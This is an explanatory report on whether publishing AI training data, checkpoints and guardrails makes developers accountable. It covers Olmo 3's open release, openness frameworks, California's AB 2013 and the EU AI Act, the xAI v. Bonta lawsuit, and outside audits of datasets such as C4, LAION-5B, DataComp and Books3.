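# Publishing training data, checkpoints and guardrails as a route to AI accountability

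## What would be published, and how could it hold developers to account?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its abilities and errors depend mostly on the material it learned from and the later training that turned it into an assistant. Hospitals, schools, companies and governments now use these models, but people outside the developer who want to know why a model behaves as it does can usually study only its answers.

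One proposal is for developers to publish their training data, meaning all the material a model learns from, in the long first stage of training and in every later one. They could also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and guardrails, which are the rules, instructions, filters and training sets used to keep the model's behaviour within limits. A handful of developers release nearly all their data and checkpoints, but most release little. Supporters hope that outsiders who can inspect this material will catch mistakes and abuses, and that developers will then have to answer for them, though this second step is the harder one to achieve.

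### From corpus to product

Making a model starts with a corpus, a very large collection of text. A well-documented example is Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released in November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team built its corpus from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, unusual lengths, repetition and languages other than English removed 84.6% of them. The team then removed exact copies, near-copies and boilerplate passages, which cut the remainder by three quarters, to 9.7 billion documents.

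The developer then has to decide how much of each kind of text the model will train on. The Olmo team sorted the surviving web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, trained many tiny models on different blends, and used the results to pick a blend. They dropped the poorest pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A developer could therefore publish at least three things from this stage: the cleaned pool of text, the code that cleaned it, and the mix used for training. The mix can differ a good deal from the pool, in ways that someone with only the pool would not know about. Olmo 3's pool has 137 billion tokens (units of text averaging about four characters of English) of computer code from the GitHub website, while its pretraining mix has 409 billion, because the model trained on that code about three times over.

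In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a batch of several million tokens. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and went through this cycle more than half a million times. The weights mostly capture general patterns, but sometimes they store training text so closely that the model can reproduce it. This is called memorization, and it is more likely for passages that appear many times in the corpus.

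Training runs can crash, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. Checkpoints therefore exist whether or not anyone plans to publish them, and the developer decides whether to keep them and share them. A checkpoint from before the end of training is called an intermediate checkpoint. Anyone who has its weights can run the partly trained model and question it. Resuming the training exactly also requires the optimizer state, which is a set of extra numbers, such as running averages of recent adjustments to each weight, that the program uses to calculate the next adjustment.

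A newly pretrained model just continues whatever text it receives, so it needs post-training to become a useful assistant. The Olmo team trained its model first on worked answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally, using rewards, on problems, many of which a program could mark. Each step has its own dataset and produces another checkpoint.

Much of what people call safety behaviour is trained into a model's weights during post-training, through examples of requests that the model should refuse or handle carefully. A company that offers a model to the public usually also adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), filters that screen questions and answers, and a written policy. These guardrails are outside the weights, so publishing the weights does not disclose them. White, Osborne and colleagues observed in *The Model Openness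 Framework* (2024) that few developers disclose whether they alter, filter or replace prompts and outputs.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and the public reaches it through a website or a paid connection. Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 or Meta's Llama 3, but its training data stays largely undisclosed. Alibaba did not release the base model, the version before post-training, for its 32-billion-weight Qwen 3, so outsiders cannot check what post-training changed. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and usually its intermediate checkpoints. Examples include Olmo, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus.

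A single scale from closed to open is convenient but crude. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that policymakers should replace it with a matrix that rates the openness of data, model files, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure separately. Guardrails support their argument, because a developer can publish the rules its model is supposed to follow and withhold everything else.

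Ai2 calls what it released a "model flow", by which it means every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software that went into the models. Base training had three stages. Midtraining is a short stretch on higher-quality material, heavy on mathematics and code, and long-context extension teaches the model to handle very long documents. For each stage Ai2 published both the pool and the mix:

| Stage | Pool (tokens) | Mix (tokens) |
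|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion |
| Midtraining | 2.19 trillion | 100 billion |
| Long-context extension | 639 billion | 50 billion for the 7-billion-weight model, 100 billion for the 32-billion-weight model |

The pools overlap, so adding them up would count some data more than once. The pretraining mix is about 76% web pages, about 14% academic documents and 7% code, and the rest is mathematics, scientific papers and a small amount of Wikipedia. Researchers with limited computing power can start from a sample of 157 billion tokens. In a footnote, Ettinger and colleagues warn that the released mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, which matters to anyone who wants proof that this data produced this model.

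Besides the data, Ai2's Olmo 3 release includes all the intermediate checkpoints, the final model from each stage, the training logs, and the code for cleaning data, removing duplicates, training, and testing. According to Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), anyone may download every dataset without licence restrictions. Ai2 added longer-trained 3.1 versions in December 2025 and published redesigned training software in October 2026.

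The post-training data shows some of the guardrails, so readers can dispute them. About 86,000 (4%) of the roughly 2.25 million prompts used to teach the 32-billion-weight reasoning model to imitate good answers are safety prompts from three named collections. Another company's model, DeepSeek R1, generated the answers to them. The team also filtered out examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Reasonable people could disagree about that filter, but with most models they would never learn that such a filter existed.

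Even this release leaves some of the model's origins hidden. The Olmo team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write some of the reasoning examples in the midtraining mix. OpenAI has not published what those models were trained on, so someone tracing one of Olmo's behaviors back through the data may reach a closed model and be unable to go further. Olmo 3 is also a small system by the standards of late 2026, and the companies with the strongest models publish nothing comparable.

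### Grading a release, and naming it

White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework, put forward by the Linux Foundation, grades releases by which of 17 components they include. The lowest class, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data. Open Science adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code used to prepare them and intermediate checkpoints. The framework separates completeness (what the developer released) from openness (on what terms), and a restrictive licence on any required component except a dataset disqualifies a model. Datasets may carry any licence or none, because copyright covers most pretraining text and the developer has no right to license it. System prompts and behaviour policies are not listed as separate components.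 Developers grade themselves, other people can file disputes, and the penalty for a false claim is damage to the developer's reputation.

Whether a developer may call its model "open source" is a separate dispute, mostly about data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a counterpart for AI on 28 October 2024. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that the definition requires the complete code and the weights, but only information about the data. That information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

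The OSI's reasons for not requiring developers to release all training data are largely legal. Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, which dates from the drafting stage, uses the example of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, a very open family of models. The Pile went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, yet it appears to be legal to share in Japan. If all data had to be released, it is unclear whether Pythia would be open source only in Japan, or whether it would have stopped being open source when the dataset went offline. Some training methods never assemble a dataset in one place. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives the example of hospitals, which cannot hand out patient records, so a rule requiring all data would exclude medical models. The OSI also denies that training data is equivalent to source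 code, since people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its training data.

The definition should be clearer about how much training data developers may withhold. Open Source Initiative's *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, a note on a late draft, called training data "a benefit, not a requirement". The answers to questions about the final version say that developers must share all data that anyone may legally copy and reshare. Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* later described the requirement as the complete training data, or detailed information where distribution "isn't possible". Developers initially decide for themselves whether distribution is possible.

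At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, had endorsed the definition by the time Cassel (2024) wrote *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*. Many veterans of the free-software movement rejected it. Kuhn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, complained that the term now differs significantly from what most software-freedom advocates mean by it. The fuller copy of his essay, Software Freedom Conservancy's *Open Source AI Definition OSAID Erodes FOSS*, argues that the OSI had very few systems to examine in 2024 and so treated the first companies' practices as legitimate, without properly consulting the people whose work fills the training sets. A year later, Amanda Brock, a former OSI board member, and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition, told FOSS Force that they had not changed their minds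 about the definition (*Avoid OSAID*, 2025).

The OSI's test is reasonable for people who want to reuse and modify models, but it is the wrong test for accountability. A novelist who wants to know whether her book is in a corpus can't find out from instructions for building an equivalent corpus out of similar books. She needs the data, or at least a reliable way to query it.

### Accountability as a chain

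Accountability is a relation in which a developer must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. It works as a chain with four links:

1. The developer discloses something.
2. Someone able to judge it examines it.
3. The developer must answer for what they find.
4. Consequences follow if the answer is not good enough.

Suppose a woman's bank statement has slipped into a published training set. The Olmo team gave a bank statement as an example of something no language model should learn from. They used small models to flag documents with sensitive personal details among the PDFs they had collected, and removed 4.9% of the files remaining at that point. If a statement still got through, publishing the dataset would disclose it, but examining it would be harder because somebody would have to find a page or two among about 100 million documents. Ai2 gives a contact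 address and might well reply, but publishing a dataset doesn't oblige a developer to do so. Consequences would require a court, regulator, funder or customer with the power to make the failure expensive.

Advocates of openness tend to cover only the early steps in this chain. White and colleagues list accountability among the benefits of their framework, and say that outsiders can audit public data and models and that developers "can be notified" of problems. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives good evidence that researchers do examine what is published. In one case, they used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. But researchers who find a problem and notify the developer still cannot compel a response.

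Voluntary publication can also penalise developers for being open. The OSI sees reasons to believe that OpenAI, Anthropic and other closed developers trained on the same legally doubtful text that is in the Pile and in Ai2's earlier corpus, and it points out that proving this against a closed developer is much harder and more expensive. If so, developers who publish their data take on a legal risk that secretive ones avoid.

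The same test therefore applies to a corpus, a set of checkpoints or a list of guardrails: who can examine it, whom the developer must then answer to, and what the developer loses if its answer is bad.

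## What do developers disclose now, and what does the law require?

AI companies disclosed less about their models in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other American universities compiles. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model.) The team gives a company one point for each item it makes public in enough detail, up to 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, published in December, scored 13 companies. They averaged 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they trained with, and how people use the finished models.

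Part of that fall comes from changes in how the index was compiled. The 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria (Stanford University, 2025), and the project's own website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, says the team made several of them stricter. The team also scored some companies for the first time, including the two that came last. Much of the 2024 rise had come from companies submitting reports with information they had never published, whereas in 2025 the team had to gather the evidence itself for six of the 13 companies.

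But some companies did become less transparent. Meta was not one of those six, and it still lost 29 points. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and then stopped. Companies that release their models' weights also vary widely in what else they disclose. Among developers of open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

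### What gets lost between releases

A company's total covers everything from its data to its usage policies. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, looked only at pretraining and followed disclosure from one model to its successor. They used 24 of the Index's indicators, on matters such as data sources, data processing and training compute, to score 41 entries from 17 model families, with a cut-off of 29 August 2026. Each entry was a single release or a group of variants documented together. ChatGPT drafted the scores from technical reports and other official documents, and both researchers checked every score. The second checker could see the first one's decisions, so the study doesn't show how often two people working separately would have agreed.

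The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 out of 24, while the 14 that Islam and Zaman classify as open source or reproducible averaged 16.07. The highest open-weight score was 10, and the lowest score in the other group was 14. The gap is partly a result of how the researchers grouped the models. They sorted them by the availability of training code and data, which also earns points on some indicators.

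Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Meta's report on the first Llama listed its data sources and gave each one's share. No later Llama report contains an equivalent breakdown, although Llama 3.1 came with a better account of how Meta processed the data.

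An unchanged total can hide losses too. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained points for describing its web crawling, the mix of subject areas in its data and its computing hardware. It lost points on the amount of computing used in the final training run, who provided that computing, and model dependencies, meaning the development path behind the base model.

A developer can lose a point without withdrawing anything, because Islam and Zaman credited older documents only where the developer said explicitly that they still applied. They also scored strictly. None of the 41 entries got the point for external access to data, even though anyone can download Olmo 3's. None of the 14 open entries got the point for stating which languages its corpus contains, although a determined outsider could work this out for Olmo 3 from its data. The scores therefore measure what developers document,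 which matters because most people will never process trillions of tokens to answer a question that the developer could have answered in a table. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Islam and Zaman found a developer that adequately reports how far its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate its model.

### What California and the European Union ask for

Developers who disclose voluntarily can stop with the next release. California and the European Union now make some disclosure compulsory.

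California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their own websites before offering Californians a generative AI system (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The requirement covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones, and applies again after every substantial modification. Retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law has narrow exemptions for security, aviation and national defence, but none for small companies or open-weight releases.

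The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets on twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces them:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. how many data points they contain, in general ranges if the developer prefers;
4. what types of data points these are;
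5. whether any are under copyright, trademark or patent;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them;
10. when the data was collected;
11. when the developer first used it;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which is data that a program generated.

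Several of these disclosures need only a yes or a no. An earlier version of the bill required more. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the bill through the legislature and found that "a description" of the data became "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and vague definitions.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Unlike California, the EU provides a template, which the European Commission issued in July 2025. It has sections on general facts about the model and its data, the data sources by type, and data processing, including how the developer respected copyright opt-outs. The most specific requirement under either law is that developers that crawled the web must list the top 10% of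 the domains they took content from, ranked by volume, with a lighter rule for smaller firms. The duty to publish a summary began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

### What companies have filed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted statements under the Californian law, and Shen and colleagues compared them. OpenAI's short statement lists "publicly available data", data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI adds that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its datasets. According to Popular AI, it also says its data collection began around 2018. Google wrote one brief statement for all of its generative AI, including advertising, YouTube and its Gemini models. Google is more candid than OpenAI about copyright, conceding that its datasets "may include" protected material. It also concedes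 that some contain personal information.

Anthropic's filing is the most thorough of the three. The company tried to address every topic the law lists and gave some detail about how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues still judged that none of the three filings is specific enough to protect anybody's copyright or personal data, or to push a developer to change its practices. That judgment is hard to dispute, because "publicly available data" collected since 2018 could describe most of the internet.

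The European form seems to work better when developers fill it in. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised a way of grading the summaries and applied it to five public ones. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for its SmolLM model and the one for Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Phi's score also fell from 9 points to 3 over its last three entries in Islam and Zaman's audit. Five summaries are a small sample, and most came from developers who favour openness. But they show that a small team can complete the form, which makes it hard for a company with billions of dollars to claim that it lacks the means.

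In March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues could find no summary from three of the biggest companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data inside other documents, which is much less than the template requires. Blankvoort and colleagues presumed that these companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring it. Some had also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Wan and colleagues found that its signatories scored slightly higher on the Index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

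That one-year grace period ended on 2 August 2026, and a developer that fails to publish a required summary now risks a fine. Almost three months later, Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, still described early compliance with the two laws as "broad and vague" at best, though his main example was OpenAI's Californian filing. The large companies' conduct before August is weak evidence of what they will do now that they can be fined under the European rule.

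### xAI v. Bonta

California's law may not survive in its present form. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025, days before the law took effect.

xAI's first argument concerns property. Its complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports the company's claim that forcing it to reveal trade secrets does just that. The second argument concerns speech. The First Amendment limits the state's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which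 California would need a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. The company also calls the law too vague to follow.

California's lawyers answer that the summaries give facts about a product, as sellers of many other goods must, and help people compare systems and see where biases or limitations might come from. They add that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a particular secret it would have to publish.

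On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. He thought it likely that the law regulates commercial speech and so faces a milder test, under which it must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, he wrote that it "strains credulity" to think no consumer could use the information, and gave the example of a buyer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He also found the list of topics clear enough to defeat the vagueness claim at this stage. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the speech claim, because the evidence might show that such summaries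 do little to help consumers.

xAI took that opening to the federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its brief: the only interest California had put forward was consumer curiosity, which the judge accepted is not enough, and he then speculated that the state might prove something better later. Bonta replied that helping consumers choose between products is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. He had support from a free-speech organisation. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief arguing that laws which spread accurate information about products deserve a relaxed standard of review, a position that Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets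 out.

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a fair question because the statute introduces its list of topics with "including, but not limited to". The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must comply in the meantime. The ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on speech might also threaten the transparency rules in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models.

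xAI argues that the summaries are worthless to consumers but valuable to its rivals. Both could be true, since a competitor's engineers might learn a lot from a list of sources that means nothing to a shopper. But xAI has already posted a filing that names only broad groups of data, and it's difficult to see what secret that gave away. California's lawyers defend the law by stressing how little it requires, but that also limits what anyone can learn from the filings. Bernal's buyer, for example, could not find out from OpenAI's filing whether the model had been trained on any medical data.

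### Which level of access answers which question

Shen and colleagues divide data transparency into levels according to what an outsider receives, then ask which level is enough for each purpose. A good test case from popular AI is an illustrator who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on one of her drawings.

| Level | What an outsider receives | What the illustrator could learn |
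|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A description of the data and how the developer obtained it | Which kinds of source the developer used, and when |
| Membership query | A yes or no about a given item | Whether the drawing is in the data |
| Subset access | A part or a sample of the data | Something only if the drawing happens to be in that part |
| Full access | All the data | Whether the drawing is there, if she can search for it |

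An artist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawing could start with the developer's documentation. From the Californian filings, she would learn that the developer used public internet data over a period of years, which doesn't settle whether her drawing was included. A European summary might list the website where she posts her work. That would be a useful lead, but she still wouldn't know whether the crawler reached her page or whether the developer's filters removed her drawing.

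A sample would hardly be more useful to an artist checking whether a developer trained on her drawing. If the developer released a random 1% of its images, a drawing it had used once would have a 1 in 100 chance of appearing, so its absence would be almost no evidence that the developer hadn't used it. Full access would let her find out, if she had the tools to search billions of images, but it would also give her everyone else's pictures. She needs at least a membership query, which would check whether a particular image is in the training data. Shen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for copyright holders in general, and found no current policy that requires developers to offer one.

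Even a query service could mislead the illustrator, because a search for exact matches would return "no" if the developer had cropped or resized her drawing, or had collected a copy that somebody else posted. Shen and colleagues describe the same problem with text, where a search for matching strings misses paraphrases and translations. The illustrator can't check a "no" herself. Prompting the model for something like her drawing is not a reliable test, because a model may have memorized an image without reproducing it on request. Somebody with access to the data, perhaps a regulator or an assessor working in confidence, would have to confirm that the service's answers are true.

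Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for this mismatch between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. AB 2013's supporters hoped it would ease concerns about copyright and privacy, among others, but the law requires documentation from which a person can't learn whether her work or data was used.

### Getting companies to comply, and to change

Even if a legislature required the right disclosures, companies might make them badly or not at all, which Shen and colleagues call the enforcement gap. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalties. Enforcement would probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation, and the state's justice department has asked for money to enforce AB 2013. A private person can sue only if she lost money because the developer failed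 to disclose, which is much harder to show than harm from the training itself. By comparison, fines for breaching the AI Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

A developer that trained on data of doubtful legality may find it cheaper not to disclose that data in California. Disclosure could give a future plaintiff evidence, and Anthropic settled one copyright suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Fines of $2,500 would have to accumulate for a very long time to outweigh that risk.

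Checking whether a disclosure is true is harder still. Advocates often compare training-data summaries to nutrition labels on food, but Shen and colleagues think the comparison is less encouraging than it sounds. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The agency had many scientists and was checking claims that a laboratory can test, whereas few government bodies have staff who could audit a training set. Nobody can confirm from a model's answers alone that a developer correctly reported the size or licences of its data.

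An impact gap exists when the right information is disclosed and the rules are enforced, but nothing changes. Consumers may not understand the disclosures, or may have no alternative. If every model that writes good news copy was trained on copyrighted journalism, a reader who objects can't choose a different one. Companies can also respond in perverse ways. After American law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carries little risk of a penalty. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company. It is surely true, but it gives a copyright holder nothing to act on. Shen and colleagues would rather have disclosures written for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can turn technical detail into something the public can use. That seems right, but these readers would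 need more detail than either law now requires, since an expert can do no more with "publicly available data" than anyone else.

Orr objects to the emphasis on contents, arguing that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr thinks documentation makes the problem worse because developers write it afterwards and turn a messy series of judgement calls into a tidy account that makes their decisions seem inevitable.

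The reasons matter less to the illustrator, who wants to know whether her drawing is in the data, than to speakers of a small language that a model handles badly. A complete list of documents would show these speakers that their language is nearly absent, but not whether the crawler missed it, a quality filter removed it or nobody thought to look for it. Releasing the crawling and filtering code, as the most open developers do, would narrow down the cause, but it would not explain why someone set the filter where they did. A developer that is accountable for its data would have to be able to explain that choice.

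## What have outsiders found in released training data?

Researchers have used a public corpus, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), to measure how much text a filter removes from particular groups of speakers. Google researchers built C4 from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Google published the scripts for making it, but running them cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) therefore released a copy that anyone could download. They also released a copy made without one of the filters, a blocklist that removed any document containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude completions.

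The two copies differed by about 30 million documents, which the blocklist had removed. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 of these documents by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. They also sorted documents by dialect, using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough, because such a model may rely partly on slang that is itself on the blocklist. Still, the gap is large, and nobody could have measured it from the finished corpus alone.

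Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using blocklists and opened a public page where others could report problems with C4. But models including Google's T5 had already been trained on the filtered text, and Google had no duty to respond.

### Abuse images, résumés and pirated books

The audit of LAION-5B had the largest consequences. The dataset lists 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it for research, and the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained their image generators on parts of it. In September 2023 someone in the field tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had seen keywords in a public dataset that suggested it might contain child sexual abuse images.

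Thiel's team checked the dataset without looking at the images, by comparing it against child-protection organisations' databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) used both exact fingerprints and fingerprints that still match after small changes to an image. He also searched for images similar to the matches and ran automatic classifiers to find abuse images that were not yet in any database. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

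LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023. LAION's filters, which it had described as rigorous, had missed the links. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added that European data protection law required immediate deletion of the material.

LAION took eight months to repair the dataset. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied 16.2 million digital fingerprints, and LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links that matched these or a further list from Thiel. LAION treats that number as an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead and nobody opened them to check. It also removed links, reported by Human Rights Watch, to private information about children. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion links.

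LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before Stanford published them, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint has some merit, because people who find security flaws normally warn the software's maintainers before publishing, and the delay here left the links public for longer.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel called for companies to withdraw these "tainted models". Stanford had identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. The company Runway removed it from the Hugging Face website the day before LAION's announcement, and days after a Berkeley researcher had asked why it was still there. Runway said the removal was planned.

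The LAION audit achieved much of what accountability requires, but it had unusual advantages because the material was plainly illegal and expert organisations already had lists that could be used to search for it. Even so, LAION could only urge people who had downloaded the old dataset to delete or clean their copies.

Personal information is much more common and much less likely to get a dataset withdrawn. Academic researchers released DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions, in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries, and found credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

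To estimate the number of résumés, the researchers used software that reads text in images and searched for words such as "curriculum vitae". They found 3,634 downloadable images, removed the illegible, fake and irrelevant ones, and looked online for the people in the remaining 805. For 168 of the résumés, they found a profile or news story that matched the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or graduation year. Scaling up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of real people. The true number is probably higher because a keyword search misses many.

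The dataset's curators had tried to protect people by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector over 100,000 images and checked by hand the ones where the curators' tool had found no face. The tool had missed human faces in 854 images, which implies at least 100 million such images in the full dataset. Most of the missed faces are tiny, so many of the people would be hard to recognise, but some faces are clear and have names attached.

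The curators had already warned that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be present. People can ask for removal through a tool on Hugging Face, but they first have to suspect that their data is in the dataset. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2.2 million times, and no correction could reach all those copies. Hong and colleagues therefore call mainly on state attorneys general to investigate companies that use such datasets, and on legislatures to stop treating whatever a crawler can reach as "publicly available".

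Authors eventually got something close to a membership query for Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 plain-text books from a pirate website. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, posted it in 2020 so that people outside the big companies could train on books too. Books3 became part of the Pile, and Meta named it as a source in its report on the first Llama. But the collection had no proper catalogue, so for three years an author had no easy way to find out whether her work was in it.

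In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner extracted the ISBNs from the files and matched them to titles and authors. *The Atlantic* published a searchable list of the books with his article *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech*. A Danish anti-piracy group had already got the main host to take the collection down, and authors suing AI companies have relied on the collection as evidence. Because Presser had published the files and Meta had named them as a source, a novelist who found her book in the list had good reason to think that Meta had trained on it, but she learned nothing about companies that had not disclosed their sources.

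### Test questions in the training data

Developers advertise their models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions were in the training data, a problem called benchmark contamination, the model may have memorized the answers, and its score is a poor guide to how it will handle new questions. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches to the expected answers of several text-writing tests and found between 2% and 25% of them.

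Exact matching misses reworded test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for "semantic duplicates", training examples that look different from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. They took a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test question, they had one of Google's Gemini models judge which of the passages with very similar embeddings were duplicates. When they checked 190 pairs by hand, they found that Gemini rarely gave false positives but missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate.

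Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The Olmo team's method for removing test questions would have caught only 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates and 5.8% of those from CodeForces. One of Olmo 3's post-training datasets also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed this error.

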